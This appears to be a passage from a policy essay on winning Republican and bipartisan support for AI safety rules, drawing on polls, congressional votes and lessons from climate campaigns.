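Engagious found that participants supported all six measures it tested, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrust bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not hold itself back if the United States did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

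Support might fall once opponents explain the drawbacks. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September Politico poll which found that 63% of Americans see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to put the American lead first. A Republican who supports testing in a poll may oppose it after hearing that it would help China.

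The easiest policies to pass may also do the least to reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose a child-safety bill has a 90% chance of becoming law and would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1%, while a testing bill has a 10% chance and would cut it by 20%. The testing bill's expected reduction is more than twice as large (2% versus 0.9%), but a group that pursued it would probably have no new law to show its donors.

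### Disclose funding from the start

Humans First did not explain its origins before its critics did. Journalists and opponents soon found out who had set it up, and they could present this as something the group had hidden. They would have had less to expose if Humans First had disclosed the loan and its terms at launch.

But disclosure would not have made the money acceptable to everyone. The American Conservation Coalition's grants from liberal foundations were public, and critics used them as evidence that the group was not really conservative. There seems to be no experiment on how conservatives react when they learn who pays for an AI campaign. Most ordinary supporters, like the protesters in Kenilworth, may never ask who funds it.

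Congressional staff, journalists and rival activists do ask about a group's funding, and they influence whether a Republican legislator can safely appear with the group. They also care who the donor is. Axios reports that Anthropic's reputation differs by only one point between the parties, so Republican voters may not mind that it funds Public First Action. The Trump administration may, because Anthropic infuriated it by refusing to lift safeguards on its technology. A group that wants conservatives' trust would gain more from finding conservative donors than from disclosing liberal ones.

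### Judge success by votes

Almost all the Republicans who joined climate caucuses or signed letters about tax credits voted for the law that cut the credits. What people say about AI may be just as poor a guide to what they will do. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, about 43% of people said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one.

The Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws was one of several lopsided votes on AI. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which blocks the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI* notes that a House committee passed an AI security bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. Such votes show that agreement is possible, but they are weak evidence of what campaigners achieved, because almost nobody took a risk by joining the majority.

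A close vote would be more informative, and there could be one on a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would set some national safety guidelines and stop states from regulating AI developers. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes the bill, found that 56% of the voters it surveyed in Obernolte's California district opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic risk. A Republican who voted against the bill would be siding with voters like these over AI companies and probably over the party's leaders.

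Counting votes in Congress would miss much of what has happened so far, though, because neither Trump's June order nor the Commerce Department's temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's models required a vote. Bannon thinks any slowdown "is going to have to be executive action", according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). A fairer measure would count all binding decisions, including executive orders and enforcement, and give more credit to officials who took a risk to make them.

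### Risks of recruiting

Allies can change what a campaign is about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A new ally who wants to attract supporters therefore has good reason to talk about other issues, as Humans First did when it turned to data centers. Engagious recommends starting with present harms and then moving on to catastrophic ones, which could keep both on the agenda, but campaigners can easily stop at present harms if those attract enough people.

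An advocate who appeals to one party can also repel the other. Merkley and Stecula's research on climate suggests that Republicans react against what Democratic leaders say, and Democrats have become prominent advocates of slowing AI. Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Stan reports that in September Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI. Kremer and Bannon could likewise put off Democrats, whose votes a law would probably need.

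Sanders and Bannon tried to avoid this by appearing at the same event that month. They agreed that AI needs more oversight, but Sanders called for a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American computer chips. Their appearance got attention, but the climate megastudy gives little reason to expect Republicans to follow a bipartisan coalition.

Some writers on AI safety forums therefore advise against giving the cause any partisan label. They suggest describing AI safety as a technical problem, in terms that appeal to everyone, and encouraging people of all political views to agree on that description. They would keep it separate from AI ethics, which deals with problems such as biased systems and which many conservatives associate with the left, but they would not attack that field. They also recommend standard safety tests, shared incident records and expert meetings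 before politicians take sides. Their main precedent is the ozone layer, where clear evidence and the industry's cooperation helped keep the parties from dividing.

This advice conflicts with a messenger strategy, which works by appealing to group identity. Other contributors to the same forums want more contact with conservatives, in language that conservatives use, and one objects to asking either side to hide its politics. The neutral approach was easier before Trump began to blame Democrats for threatening AI, but some evidence still supports it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, but that their views of AI scientists are less politicised. Independent experts who describe real incidents could persuade some people in both parties without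 coming to represent either one.

Private briefings avoid a public label, but they don't give legislators visible support from voters. A campaign could start with briefings and recruit public champions only after it knows which policy they would defend. That order would make it harder for a new ally to redefine the cause.

### Whether voters are the obstacle

Some campaigners think that voters already agree with them, and that the real obstacles are the White House and the industry's donors. Republican support for testing models before release fits this view. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, likewise found that these voters favor candidates who would regulate AI companies, although the Institute itself campaigns for such rules. More surprisingly, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who now works for OpenAI, told Politico in *Job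 losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* that Republican voters mostly reject the idea that having no regulation is best.

If that is right, conservative campaigners should spend less on persuading the public and more on reaching the few people who influence Trump. His views on AI may be easier to change than those of millions of voters, and he can act without waiting for Congress. But the next president could reverse an executive order, and so could Trump after hearing from a donor. A law would last longer, and most Republican legislators have so far followed his lead.

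Voters may also agree without caring much. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how Trump is handling AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, but a legislator needs to know how many of them would base their vote on it. Climate campaigners wrongly took broad support for a carbon dividend as a sign that Republican legislators could safely vote for one. AI campaigners could look for better evidence in Republican primaries by checking whether candidates who support mandatory testing gain or lose votes when AI companies spend money against them.
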